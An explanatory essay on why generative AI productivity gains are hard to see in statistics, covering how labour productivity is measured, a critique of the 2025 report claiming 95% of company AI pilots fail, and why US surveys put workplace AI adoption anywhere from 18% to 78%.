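# Why AI productivity gains resist measurement: personal tool use, company pilots and unmeasured work

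## How productivity is measured and where personal AI use is lost

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that produces text, code or images on request. Many people use it at work on their own initiative, often through a free account or one they pay for themselves, and many of them are sure that it saves them time. Yet company projects and national statistics show small effects or none. The economist Robert Solow pointed out a similar mismatch for computers in 1987. Whether the gains are real but missing from the figures because the use is hidden depends on what a productivity figure measures, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word.

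### Output over hours

Labour productivity is a ratio. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the American figures and sets out the formula in a chapter of its methods handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*:

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

"Real" means adjusted for price changes. The ratio of output to hours grows by roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours, so it rises when people produce more in the same time or the same amount in less time. The ratio doesn't include which tools people used, so the same output and hours give the same result whether staff used a chatbot, used a better spreadsheet or just concentrated for longer.

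For large sectors, BLS measures output as value added, which is the value of what firms sell minus the cost of the energy, materials and services they buy to make it. A consultancy that sells $260,000 of reports in a week and spends $60,000 on rent, electricity and outside research adds $200,000 of value. Subtracting these purchases prevents double counting, since the outside research already appears in the accounts of whoever sold it. The value added by all industries sums to gross domestic product (GDP).

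The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* specifies hours actually worked, rather than paid, contractual or usual hours. This measure excludes paid holidays and sick leave but includes unpaid overtime. American statisticians start with the hours employers report paying for, subtract paid leave, and add an estimate of unpaid work off the clock, as BLS explains in *A New Methodology for Estimating Hours Worked for U.S. Labor Productivity Measurement*. Time that people spend at work without working, such as coffee breaks and machine downtime, still counts as hours worked.

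*Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016) analyzes 35,548 time diaries that American employees kept between 2003 and 2012. The employees spent nearly 7% of their time at the workplace, or 34 minutes a day, on something other than work, and about half of that time was spent eating.

Output is also hard to measure, especially in services, where there is seldom a unit to count. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, mostly estimates real output by dividing dollar values by a price index. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods*, sales are $14 and the price index is 112, so real output is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 in base-year prices. The result depends on the index. If a legal opinion gets better and costs the same, the index should fall so that real output rises. BEA generally does adjust its price indexes for quality, but Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in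 *Making AI Count*, argue that the usual techniques work much better for cars, whose features are observable and fairly stable, than for services.

Governments and many non-profits often provide services that have no sale price, so BEA estimates their output mainly from what they pay their staff. Output measured this way can hardly grow faster than the labour used to produce it, so BLS leaves these activities out of its main productivity figures.

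### Bought, tolerated and unknown use

Some employers buy an AI tool for their staff, so they have a contract, an invoice and usually logs of who used it and how much. Others tolerate use they did not arrange. For example, a manager knows that the team drafts with ChatGPT on personal accounts, but does not object and keeps no record. Still other employers do not know that their staff use AI.

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's knowledge or approval. The Australian government guidance *Manage unapproved AI use* counts any use outside official policy as shadow AI, which includes most use that employers tolerate. Personal tool use, by contrast, means working with a free or self-paid account, whether or not the employer knows.

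The boundary between personal and company use of AI shifts over time. Isarta's *Shadow AI* describes a June 2025 French survey by the research institute Inria and the data scientists' group datacraft, which sorted employers' responses into deterrence, passivity, permissiveness and structured support. The pioneering organisations had passed through several of these. Within a year, an employer can go from not knowing that an analyst uses a chatbot to tolerating it to paying for it, without any change in the reports she writes.

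Surveys of workers can miss AI use because, as Goldschlag (2026) points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, specialised software may contain AI without the user knowing. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, also report that 24.6% of companies in a Census Bureau survey did not know whether they had used AI in 2022, up from 6.7% in 2018. Some of the rise may be because the bureau changed the answer options in between. The later question covered 2020 to 2022, so this uncertainty concerns AI use almost entirely before ChatGPT came out.

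### One saved hour

Suppose an analyst used to need five hours for a market report and now finishes in four. Timing her work would show the gain. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, a survey of the evidence by a technology news site, argues that each level beyond the individual worker needs a different measurement, and that the gain may not carry over from one level to the next.

An analyst who uses a chatbot might finish a report in four hours instead of five. The report may still wait until Thursday for her manager's review, in which case the client gets it no sooner. Or a colleague on her team may spend half an hour checking the chatbot's figures, which uses up half the time she saved. If the company sells the report for a fixed fee, the fee and the analyst's salary are the same either way. The company's accounts change only if it sells another report, charges more for this one or pays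 for fewer hours.

The effect of a consultancy's new report on GDP depends on who buys it and whether it is additional work. A new report for a foreign client raises GDP. If the client is a domestic company, the report is a purchased input, so the seller's value added rises and the buyer's falls by the same amount until the buyer sells more as a result. If the consultancy took the job from a competitor, GDP doesn't change.

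The hours people save with generative AI don't all turn into measured productivity, partly because it seems to be a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that brings its full benefits only after they have reorganised work around it. Coyle and Poquiz compare it with steam. If anyone had compiled tables of what each industry bought and sold at the time, they would have shown more steam engines being bought and more cotton being produced, but not the factory system that connected the two.

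Reorganising work also costs money before it earns any. Goldschlag cites work by McElheran and colleagues on US manufacturers that adopted AI, whose labour productivity fell at first and grew later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The survey's questions cover AI use only up to 2022, so this is mostly evidence about older kinds of AI. It is still relevant to personal chatbots, which involve little or no reorganisation because one person does the same job in the same order, somewhat faster.

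### Seventy-seven hours

The whole consultancy has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. If 35 of them use generative AI and each saves 5.5% of their hours, close to what American users report in surveys, that makes 2.2 hours per user and 77 hours for the company, or 1.9% of its total. Time saved here means the extra time users would have needed to do the same work without AI. The company-wide saving is almost two thirds smaller than the users' 5.5%, even with nothing hidden, because the other 65 employees saved no time.

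The company starts with value added of $200,000 a week, or $50 per hour worked. The productivity statisticians would record next depends on what happens to the 77 hours.

| Use of the 77 hours | Real value added | Hours counted | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | 4,000 | $50.00 |
| More sales | $203,850 | 4,000 | $50.96 |
| Better reports, price index adjusted for quality | $203,850 | 4,000 | $50.96 |
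| Better reports, price index not adjusted | $200,000 | 4,000 | $50.00 |
| On-the-job leisure | $200,000 | 4,000 | $50.00 |
| Fewer paid hours | $200,000 | 3,923 | $50.98 |

The figure for more sales assumes that the freed hours earn as much as ordinary ones, which requires clients who want more reports. In both rows for better reports, clients pay more for improved work, and value added in dollars rises to $203,850. If the price index is adjusted for the improvement in quality, real output rises too. If the higher price is counted as inflation, dividing by the index removes the whole increase.

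On-the-job leisure is paid time that a worker has freed and does not use for work. It changes neither output nor hours at work, so the official ratio stays the same. Burda and colleagues distinguish output per hour at work from output per hour of actual effort, and only the effort-based figure would rise here. By their estimate, 100 employees would already have spent about 275 hours a week at the workplace not working, which leaves 3,725 hours of effort at about $53.70 each. With 77 fewer hours of effort and output unchanged, the figure would rise 2%, to about $54.80. Time not worked would rise by more than a quarter, which should show up in time diaries but not in the official ratio. The exception is a salaried employee who uses the saved time to stop answering email at night. That should raise measured productivity a little, because BLS includes unpaid evening work in its hours.

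Cutting paid hours raises productivity but not GDP, at least until the workers produce something elsewhere. In a government office, most of the productivity gain would be missing from the statistics, because measured output would fall along with payroll.

### Four explanations for the missing gain

The figures in that table are the same whether or not the manager knew. The extra $3,850 reaches the company's books through an invoice to a client, and it enters GDP whether the 35 employees used approved licences or private accounts on their phones. Secret use leaves only the cause of the increase unrecorded. Measured value added is even slightly higher with free accounts, because a subscription paid for by the company would be deducted as a bought-in service.

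The result is an attribution gap, in which statisticians count the output but nobody credits it to AI because no one recorded the use. Highfill and Samuels note that the US national accounts had no line for AI as of February 2026. Unmeasured AI input shows up in the residual, the part of output growth left after statisticians account for labour, capital and purchases, where it is mixed with other unexplained growth. In June 2026 BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. Those statistics concern the production of AI, through data centres, algorithms and energy, and would not identify how an analyst used a chatbot.

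The gap can do more damage inside a company, where hidden AI use can make a project look worthless. Suppose managers run a pilot, a limited trial of a tool before they decide whether to adopt it widely, and compare its users with colleagues who have already been quietly using ChatGPT. They will find little difference and may conclude that AI does little. *The rise of 'shadow productivity' in the age of AI* (2026), by Trevor Yu of Nanyang Technological University, uses "shadow productivity" to mean gains that company systems do not register. The term is a fair description of what appraisal forms and dashboards miss, but it does not apply to GDP. Hidden use cannot make national productivity growth look small, because GDP already includes the output.

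Weak national figures therefore need another explanation. One possibility is that workers do save time but spend it on leisure at work, on waiting for the next step, or on messages and meetings that no client pays for, so output doesn't rise. In that case, workers' reports of saved time and statistics showing no gain would both be accurate.

The benefit can also fall outside the statistics. They omit improvements in quality that the price index misses and most of what AI does for public services, where Coyle and Poquiz expect serious undervaluation. They also omit investment in the company itself. If the consultancy uses its 77 hours for training and redesigning how it writes reports, it builds intangible capital, a lasting asset without physical form. Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson argue in a Brookings article that companies book much of this kind of AI spending as a running cost,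 which understates GDP that year.

Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers among some 400 million weekly users in May 2025, and conclude that the national accounts miss much of what households get from AI. That is true when someone uses the free version to plan a holiday. But when an employee uses it to write a report that the employer sells, the national accounts include the sale without recording the tool as an input, so the problem is again one of attribution.

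The remaining explanation is that the gain is smaller than users believe, either because they overestimate it or because their use of AI creates work for somebody else. The Decoder describes a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40% of workers had received plausible but thin AI-written material in the past month, and each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. If 40 employees at the consultancy each received such material once a month, they would lose almost 80 hours, against roughly 330 saved. Both the two hours and the time savings are workers' own estimates, so this comparison is no more reliable than the savings figure. Still, the extra work could cancel a good part of the gain without AI users noticing, because other people have to do it.

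All four can be true of the same company. Of the 77 hours, 30 might not have been real, 20 might have gone to longer breaks, and 15 might have gone to improvements that price indexes don't capture. The other 12 would have become sales. Measured productivity would then rise by 0.3%, to $50.15, and the manager who did not know about the chatbots would attribute the increase to something else.

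## The 2025 report that 95% of company AI projects returned nothing

The most quoted evidence that company AI projects fail is *The GenAI Divide*, a 26-page report from July 2025. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote it with Project NANDA, a group that came out of MIT and builds infrastructure for AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own). The report states that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". It also describes a "shadow AI economy" of employees who do well with their own chatbot accounts. Many readers have put the two claims together and concluded that the gains exist and that companies are looking for them in the wrong place.

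### Who took part

Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They give very little detail about the organisations and don't explain how they chose the projects. People who attend such conferences and agree to talk about AI may well differ from those who don't. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge this and think it could have tilted the sample towards either bolder or more cautious companies.

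The report's interview guide for executives includes questions about how many pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024, how many of those now ran at scale, and whether the executive had seen a measurable return from any AI deployment. Answers to the last question would be the obvious support for "zero return", at least as far as the executives knew, but the report contains no count of them. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Werbach (2025), a professor at the Wharton business school, finds this omission deeply suspicious. Werbach read the document several times without working out where the 95% came from, and asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

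### What counted as success

The report defines success differently in three places. In the summary, a tool succeeds if it reaches production, meaning regular use after the trial. Beside the chart with the 5% figure, it succeeds if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. In the appendix, it must have gone beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. The appendix also states that returns were measured six months after the pilot.

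A tool that saves a legal team ten hours a week would pass the first test and perhaps the third, but it would pass the second only if somebody described the saving as "marked". A project can fail any of these tests and still have a positive return. Rob Wiblin (2026) points out in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the report that, under the "marked and sustained" rule, a project fails if it breaks even or won't become profitable until next year.

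The six-month wait also limits which pilots could have counted. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot had to end by December 2024 for its return to be measured six months later. Yet Challapally and colleagues report that companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. They concede that six months may be too short for complex systems and that they may therefore have understated success.

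### One in four

The report tracks two kinds of tools through the same stages. One kind is custom or task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. The other is general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

| Share of organisations | Custom or task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | over 80% |
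| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | nearly 40% |
| Success among those that piloted | 25% | about 80% |

The last row is a simple division. Challapally and colleagues give a similar rate for chatbots, about 83%, but none for custom tools.

Out of every 100 organisations, then, 40 never looked into a custom tool, and another 40 looked into one but ran no pilot. Fifteen ran a pilot that hadn't succeeded by the time of the research, and five ran one that succeeded. The 95% includes the first three groups, so 80 of the 95 ran no pilot at all. Of the 20 that did, one in four succeeded.

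The 95% figure also leaves out chatbots. If nearly 40% of organisations had put one into use and only 5% got any return from AI, then roughly 35 of every 100 must have deployed a chatbot and got nothing from it. The report says that chatbots "primarily enhance individual productivity, not P&L performance" (P&L is the profit and loss account), but it presents no accounts to support this.

One in four is the most natural reading of the chart, though not a certain one. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the report never explains whether each percentage refers to all organisations or only to those that reached the previous stage. The report's summary suggests all organisations. But another pair of figures fits neither reading. The report gives a deployment rate of about 67% for tools that companies developed with outside vendors and about 33%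 for tools built in-house. If those were success rates for pilots, the overall rate would be between 33% and 67%, above both 25% and 5%.

A table on the same page presents almost identical numbers as shares of all deployments, which makes more sense because they add up to about 100%. With three successes in the whole sample, two bought and one built would produce these numbers exactly, but that is a guess. If it is right, the advice to buy AI tools instead of building them, which the press repeated widely, rests on three deployments.

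### Two or three companies

Challapally and colleagues say they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but they report none with the 5%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 out of 100 random samples. Readers can calculate one by assuming, as Wiblin does, that the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews. Five percent of 52 is 2.6, so there were probably two or three successes.

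The exact method finds the upper limit by asking how high the true rate *p* could be before a result this low becomes very unlikely, with a probability of only 2.5%. For two successes or fewer in 52, the equation is

(1 − p)⁵² + 52p(1 − p)⁵¹ + 1,326p²(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025

where the terms are the chances of no success, one and two. The solution is 13.2%. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning in the other direction, with two successes or more, and is 0.5%. For three successes the interval runs from 1.2% to 15.9%.

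The one-in-four figure is much less certain, because it rests on only ten or eleven organisations with a pilot (20% of 52). Three successes out of ten give an interval from 7% to 65%, and two out of eleven give one from 2% to 52%. The correction to the headline is arithmetically right, but it is no basis for optimism about pilots. Wiblin goes too far in proposing that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", because the sample is tiny and a project could count as a success if its users remarked on a productivity gain, even if it made no profit.

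All these intervals allow only for chance, as if somebody had drawn the 52 organisations at random. Nobody did.

### How the number travelled

The confusion between organisations and pilots began in the report itself. Its sentence about zero return is about organisations, but the next sentence says that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", which is about pilots and sets a much higher bar than any return at all. Later the report calls 95% the "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

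On 18 August 2025, the business magazine Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing. The article, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), also gave the sample as 150 interviews, about three times the real number, and a survey of 350 employees, about twice the real number. Three days later, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated the wrong figures in the same magazine. The report was difficult to check because NANDA's website offered a form instead of the file. Werbach filled in the form, received nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to a LinkedIn post.

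On 19 August the Nasdaq, an American index heavy in technology shares, fell 1.4%, its biggest one-day drop in three weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia lost 3.5% and the data-analytics company Palantir 9.4%. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, attributes the fall partly to the NANDA report and partly to a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that investors might be in a bubble. Smith (2025), in *AI anxiety has sent markets into a tizzy*, links Palantir's fall to Andrew Left, a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price drops). No one can say how much each contributed. The 95% figure kept circulating after the sell-off, and Wiblin lists Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review among the outlets that repeated it.

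### What the authors were building

Ramesh Raskar, one of the four authors, leads Project NANDA, according to his speaker profile for the AI Engineer conference. Wiblin describes the others as a postdoctoral fellow who also works on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the founder of a startup that develops and sells agent systems. The four argue that the projects failed because current AI tools don't remember or learn from the people who use them. They recommend agents that do, connected by shared protocols, and name NANDA as one of these protocols. The acknowledgements disclose the collaboration with NANDA, but the report doesn't list the authors' commercial interests among its limitations.

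The survey by Challapally and colleagues supports this explanation only in part. When participants rated the obstacles to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about the quality of the AI's output came second. Challapally and colleagues nevertheless conclude that model quality doesn't seem to separate success from failure, and that the core barrier is that the tools don't learn. They have some evidence for this, since users complained that tools ignored their feedback and about two thirds of executives wanted systems that learn. But someone without a commercial interest in the answer might have looked first at why staff didn't want the tools.

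Kahn also points out NANDA's incentive, but sees no sign that the group skewed its results. NANDA labelled the findings preliminary, described the figures in the chart as only "directionally accurate", and warned that companies that buy AI tools may differ in other ways from companies that build them. A low success rate is also plausible. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots failed to reach production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. The definitions differ, but the share of NANDA's piloting organisations that had no success, 75%, falls between those two figures.

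Some of the interviews are more useful than the percentages because they suggest why a gain might not reach the accounts. A vice-president for procurement at a large pharmaceutical company raised a measurement problem by asking how to justify a tool that helps a team work faster but doesn't increase revenue or cut measurable costs. A manufacturing executive said the company now processed some contracts faster but nothing fundamental had changed, which sounds more like saved time that never became output.

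The largest savings came from ending outsourcing contracts in customer service and document processing, which Challapally and colleagues report saved $2–10 million a year. A company can easily see a cancelled contract in its books, but not the time a lawyer saves. If the supplier is a domestic company, though, the saving by itself adds nothing to GDP.

### Personal tools at nine companies in ten

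Only 40% of companies said they had bought a subscription to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Yet workers from over 90% of the companies reported regularly using personal AI tools for work.

The second figure counts companies in which somebody reported such use. The consultancy with 100 employees would count as one company whether 35 of them used AI or only one did. If 90 out of 100 companies of that size had one user each, the figure would be 90%, although only 0.9% of workers used AI. The real share of workers was surely much higher, since Challapally and colleagues write that almost everyone used a chatbot in some form. But many of the people they heard from were executives or heads of department, whose habits are a poor guide to those of warehouse or call centre workers.

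The report itself is inconsistent about what the 90% measures. In its chart, the figure is the share of "employees who use LLMs regularly". Three pages later, the report puts personal use at "over 40% of knowledge workers", without a source.

Lichtenberg's press article *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (2025) described the sample correctly, but its headline added the claim that most of these workers were hiding their chatbots from the IT department. Challapally and colleagues write only that the use was "often" without IT's knowledge or approval. Their interview guide for users includes questions about whether people personally use tools like ChatGPT and for which tasks, but none about whether the employer knows.

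The report also says that shadow AI "often delivers better ROI [return on investment] than formal initiatives". It puts the cost of a typical subscription at $20 a month, but its evidence for the benefit comes from interviews. In its fullest example, a corporate lawyer's mid-sized firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting. The purchased tool produced rigid summaries, while she could steer ChatGPT until she had what she needed. The tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology as ChatGPT.

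An attribution gap could arise this way because the firm's records would show an expensive tool that a lawyer avoided, while any extra work she did with ChatGPT would be recorded as ordinary legal fees. But she was comparing the quality of two drafts. The report doesn't specify how long either took, whether she handled more contracts, or whether the firm knew about ChatGPT or paid for it. She also refused to depend on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, since it didn't retain clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

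Wiblin argues that more productive employees should let a competently managed company sell more or hire fewer people, just as a faster van helps a delivery business. This is true if the rest of the business keeps up, but a faster van won't deliver more parcels if the warehouse still loads them at the old pace.

Wiblin and Whittemore also apply their doubts about the study inconsistently. Wiblin considers it too weak to teach anything new about AI, yet he says its headline should have been that almost all workers at these companies use personal AI tools regularly or constantly. In *No, 95% of AI Pilots Aren't Failing*, Whittemore faults the small sample, then treats the 90% figure as a sign that employees get massive value from AI. The 95% and 90% figures come from the same research, so if its participants are not representative enough to show how often company projects fail, they are not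 representative enough to show how widely workers use ChatGPT.

Chance alone would not overturn either number. If 47 of the 52 companies had personal users, the confidence interval would run from 79% to 97%. If three of 52 organisations had succeeded, the interval for the share with no success would still start at 84%. The problems are who took part and what the researchers counted. The 90% is probably the less reliable figure, because people who volunteer to discuss AI are more likely than others to use it. Representative surveys are a better source for the share of workers who use AI, even though American estimates range from 18% to 78%. Evaluations such as the British government's trials of Copilot are a better test of official tools.

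The researchers did not measure how many hours personal tools saved or what people did with those hours, so the amount of hidden output would be unknown even with a perfect sample. A company whose staff draft their emails with ChatGPT would count toward the 90% whether they used the saved time to take a longer lunch or to win new clients.

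## Why US surveys put AI adoption anywhere from 18% to 78%

Three surveys from late 2025 differ widely on how common AI is in American workplaces. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conducts among executives, firms that used AI accounted for 78% of employment.

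*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a staff note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares the three. The gap between 18% of firms and 41% of workers may partly reflect AI use that employers don't know about, but a share of firms and a share of workers can differ this much even if every employer knows exactly what its staff are doing.

### Who answers which question

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 nonfarm businesses with employees, and about 20,000 respond. Since November 2025, the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks.

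The Real-Time Population Survey is a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people usually answer its AI questions each quarter. The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Workers who use it very little can still say yes. In November 2025, 41% of workers said yes, 35% had used it in the past week, and only 12% had used it daily that week. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) use the same survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and call adoption "widespread but shallow".

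The Survey of Business Uncertainty had 1,032 responses in November 2025. The Atlanta Fed recruits participants by telephone to verify their positions, and doesn't pay them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI* that about 70% are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They consider this an advantage over the Census survey, whose respondents are typically not executives and may not know what AI their firm uses.

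The executives receive a list of seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A warehouse with robots therefore counts as an AI user even if nobody there has used a chatbot. Counting only text generation with large language models, the item closest to generative AI, lowers the figure from 78% of employment to 54%.

| | Census business survey | Population survey | Executive survey |
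|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone at the business | Workers | Mostly senior managers |
| Responses | About 20,000 | 5,000–6,000 | 1,032 |
| What counts | AI in any business function | Generative AI for one's job | Any of seven technologies |
| What the rate is a share of | Firms | Workers | Employment |
| Rate in late 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78% (54% for language models) |

### Ten companies

An employment-weighted rate is one in which each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees:

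employment-weighted rate = employees at firms that use AI ÷ employees at all firms

Suppose one company has 210 employees and nine others have 10 each, for a total of 300. The large company and one of the small ones use AI, so 20% of companies have adopted it. Those two companies employ 220 of the 300 people, so the employment-weighted rate is 73%. If 115 people at the large company and five at the small one use AI themselves, then 120 of the 300 workers do, or 40%.

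The same ten companies produce rates of 20%, 73% and 40%, close to the three published figures, and nobody has hidden anything.

The American economy is similarly lopsided. Allen reports that 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees and provide 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% with 250 or more provide 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. But weighting by employment changes the real figures much less than those in the example, because most large firms in the Census survey still report not using AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find that it raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%. In the executive survey, it raises the rate from 69% to 78%. The two surveys therefore differ by 46 percentage points even when both are weighted by employment.

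Allen thinks that differences in the samples probably explain a considerable share of the gap between the two. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 27% of the executive survey's sample and 2% of the Census sample. This can be checked with the Census rates by firm size that Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged over six surveys up to October 2026. The rates are 40.7% for the largest firms, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and about 22.6% for smaller ones. With the executive survey's mix of sizes, they give

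0.274 × 40.7 + 0.195 × 33.5 + 0.149 × 27.9 + 0.382 × 22.6 = 30.5%

In the executive survey, taken almost a year earlier, the actual unweighted rate was 69%. The mix of firm sizes therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, is more confident that the figures can be reconciled. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he says that the Census data show adoption of 50% to 70% among larger firms in the sectors that use AI most, and that the Census numbers are similar to those of the smaller surveys when the mix of firm sizes and industries is similar. But those sectors include information, finance and professional services, so they are a poor match for the executive survey, which Yotzov and colleagues report closely reflects the whole population of firms by industry.

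Much of the gap must therefore have other causes. A list of seven technologies may remind people of uses they wouldn't think of when asked about AI in general. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, or, as Allen suggests, they may feel pressure to present their firm as an AI user. Executives who agree to join a survey panel may also run more modern firms than those who don't. The published results can't separate these possibilities.

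### Goods, services and everything else

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that this wording was not about simple tasks such as drafting emails. It therefore left out much of what people do with chatbots at work. The think tank EIG reports that the adoption rate by this measure rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

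The wording also confused people. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's account of its interviews, in which some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no but turned out to use AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3%. Allen's figures by industry suggest that the old wording missed AI use outside a company's main line of work. A factory that used AI only in its sales office, for example, could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Manufacturing had the largest relative increase, at 159% (7.5 percentage points). In professional services, where writing and analysis are the product, the increase was 47% (10.6 points).

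The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by the economists who run the population survey and two colleagues, gives this as the main reason workers seemed so far ahead of their employers. It calls the disconnect "mostly illusory". The paper compares the American survey with a European one that lists eight AI technologies and covers any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only 21% for production. Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it for production.

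From that relationship, the economists predicted that about 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025. The new Census question gave half that, even though it was asked later in the year. Using October's production figure, they would have predicted 45%. They suggest that the American question's general wording still misses a good deal of use compared with Europe's list of specific technologies.

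This may be right, but "mostly illusory" is too strong. The new wording added about seven points to the share of firms reporting AI use, which is still less than half the share of workers who use it. Firm size and vague questions could explain most of the remaining gap, but the European comparison doesn't establish that. The change of wording does show that a low adoption rate need not mean hidden use. Many of the firms that switched from no to yes presumably knew about their AI all along and had answered a narrower question.

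### Use that firms report without having adopted AI

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded, around 10% of those it approached. Bonney and colleagues use the answers to separate firms' use of AI in business functions, such as marketing or finance, from workers' use of AI in their tasks, including where it is not a formal part of how the firm operates.

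| | Share of firms | Employment-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
| Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |

Firms that have formally adopted AI and firms whose workers use it overlap, but they are not identical groups. Bonney and colleagues write that workers "sometimes" use AI where the firm has not adopted it, and that the reverse also happens. Worker use is five percentage points more common than formal adoption, so the share of firms with only worker use must be five points larger than the share with only formal adoption. If 3% of firms had only formal adoption, for example, 8% would have only worker use. At least about 5% of all firms therefore have workers who use AI without formal adoption, which is more than a fifth of the firms where workers use it.

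Haltiwanger says the gap between the two rows was smaller than the team expected, and interprets it as firms being aware that some staff use AI for email and similar purposes. That explanation covers only use that firms know about and tolerate. The firm answers both questions, so an analyst who secretly uses a chatbot adds nothing to the 23%. The small gap means that few firms know about worker use without also having adopted AI formally, but the amount of use firms don't know about could still be large.

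### Could shadow AI explain the differences?

Allen argues that shadow AI is unlikely to still be a major reason why surveys of workers and firms disagree, because executives now report such high adoption. Early surveys found a good deal of shadow AI, and it may still be a problem for organisations.

AI use that workers conceal from their firm probably does not explain the widest gap, between 18% and 78%. Both figures come from people who answer for their firm, so concealed use should lower both. "Do not know" answers don't account for the gap either. In the last four Census surveys of 2025, 10–11% of respondents gave that answer. If all of their firms had used AI, the Census rate would have risen to about 29%, still far below the executive survey's unweighted 69%. This calculation misses managers who wrongly believe that nobody at their firm uses AI, because they would answer "no".

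The gap between the worker and firm surveys is harder to dismiss. The share of workers who use AI can't exceed the share who work at firms where somebody uses it. In the Census supplement, firms employing 41% of workers reported using AI. In the population survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI in the past week. If both figures are right and every user works at one of those firms, 86% of the firms' staff must be weekly users. That seems far too high, since Bick and colleagues find that in most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers have adopted it.

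The table below shows, at lower rates, the percentage of all workers who would be weekly users at firms that did not report such use. It uses the Census supplement's 41% first, then the executive survey's 54% for language models.

| Weekly users among staff at firms that report AI use | Left over, Census supplement | Left over, executive survey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 8% |
| 70% | 7% | none |
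| 86% | none | none |

At 50%, roughly a quarter to two fifths of weekly users would work at firms that reported no use. At 70%, the executive survey's figures would leave nothing to explain. The result depends heavily on an assumption that can't be tested with any of these surveys.

Secret use would not explain all of the remaining gap between the surveys. The population survey covers all employed adults, including government staff and the self-employed, while the Census survey covers only businesses with employees. People who answer online surveys may use AI more than others. An office manager may not count a colleague's occasional ChatGPT query as the business using AI. Some workers also conceal their use and others exaggerate it, which would distort the figures in opposite directions.

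Allen's reasoning also has a gap. An executive can truthfully report that the company uses language models without knowing that 40 people in another department use private accounts. Both business surveys would count that company as an adopter, so its shadow AI doesn't contribute to the difference between their results. High reported adoption is good evidence that few large firms use no AI, but weak evidence that they know how much of it their staff use.

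### Readings from 2026

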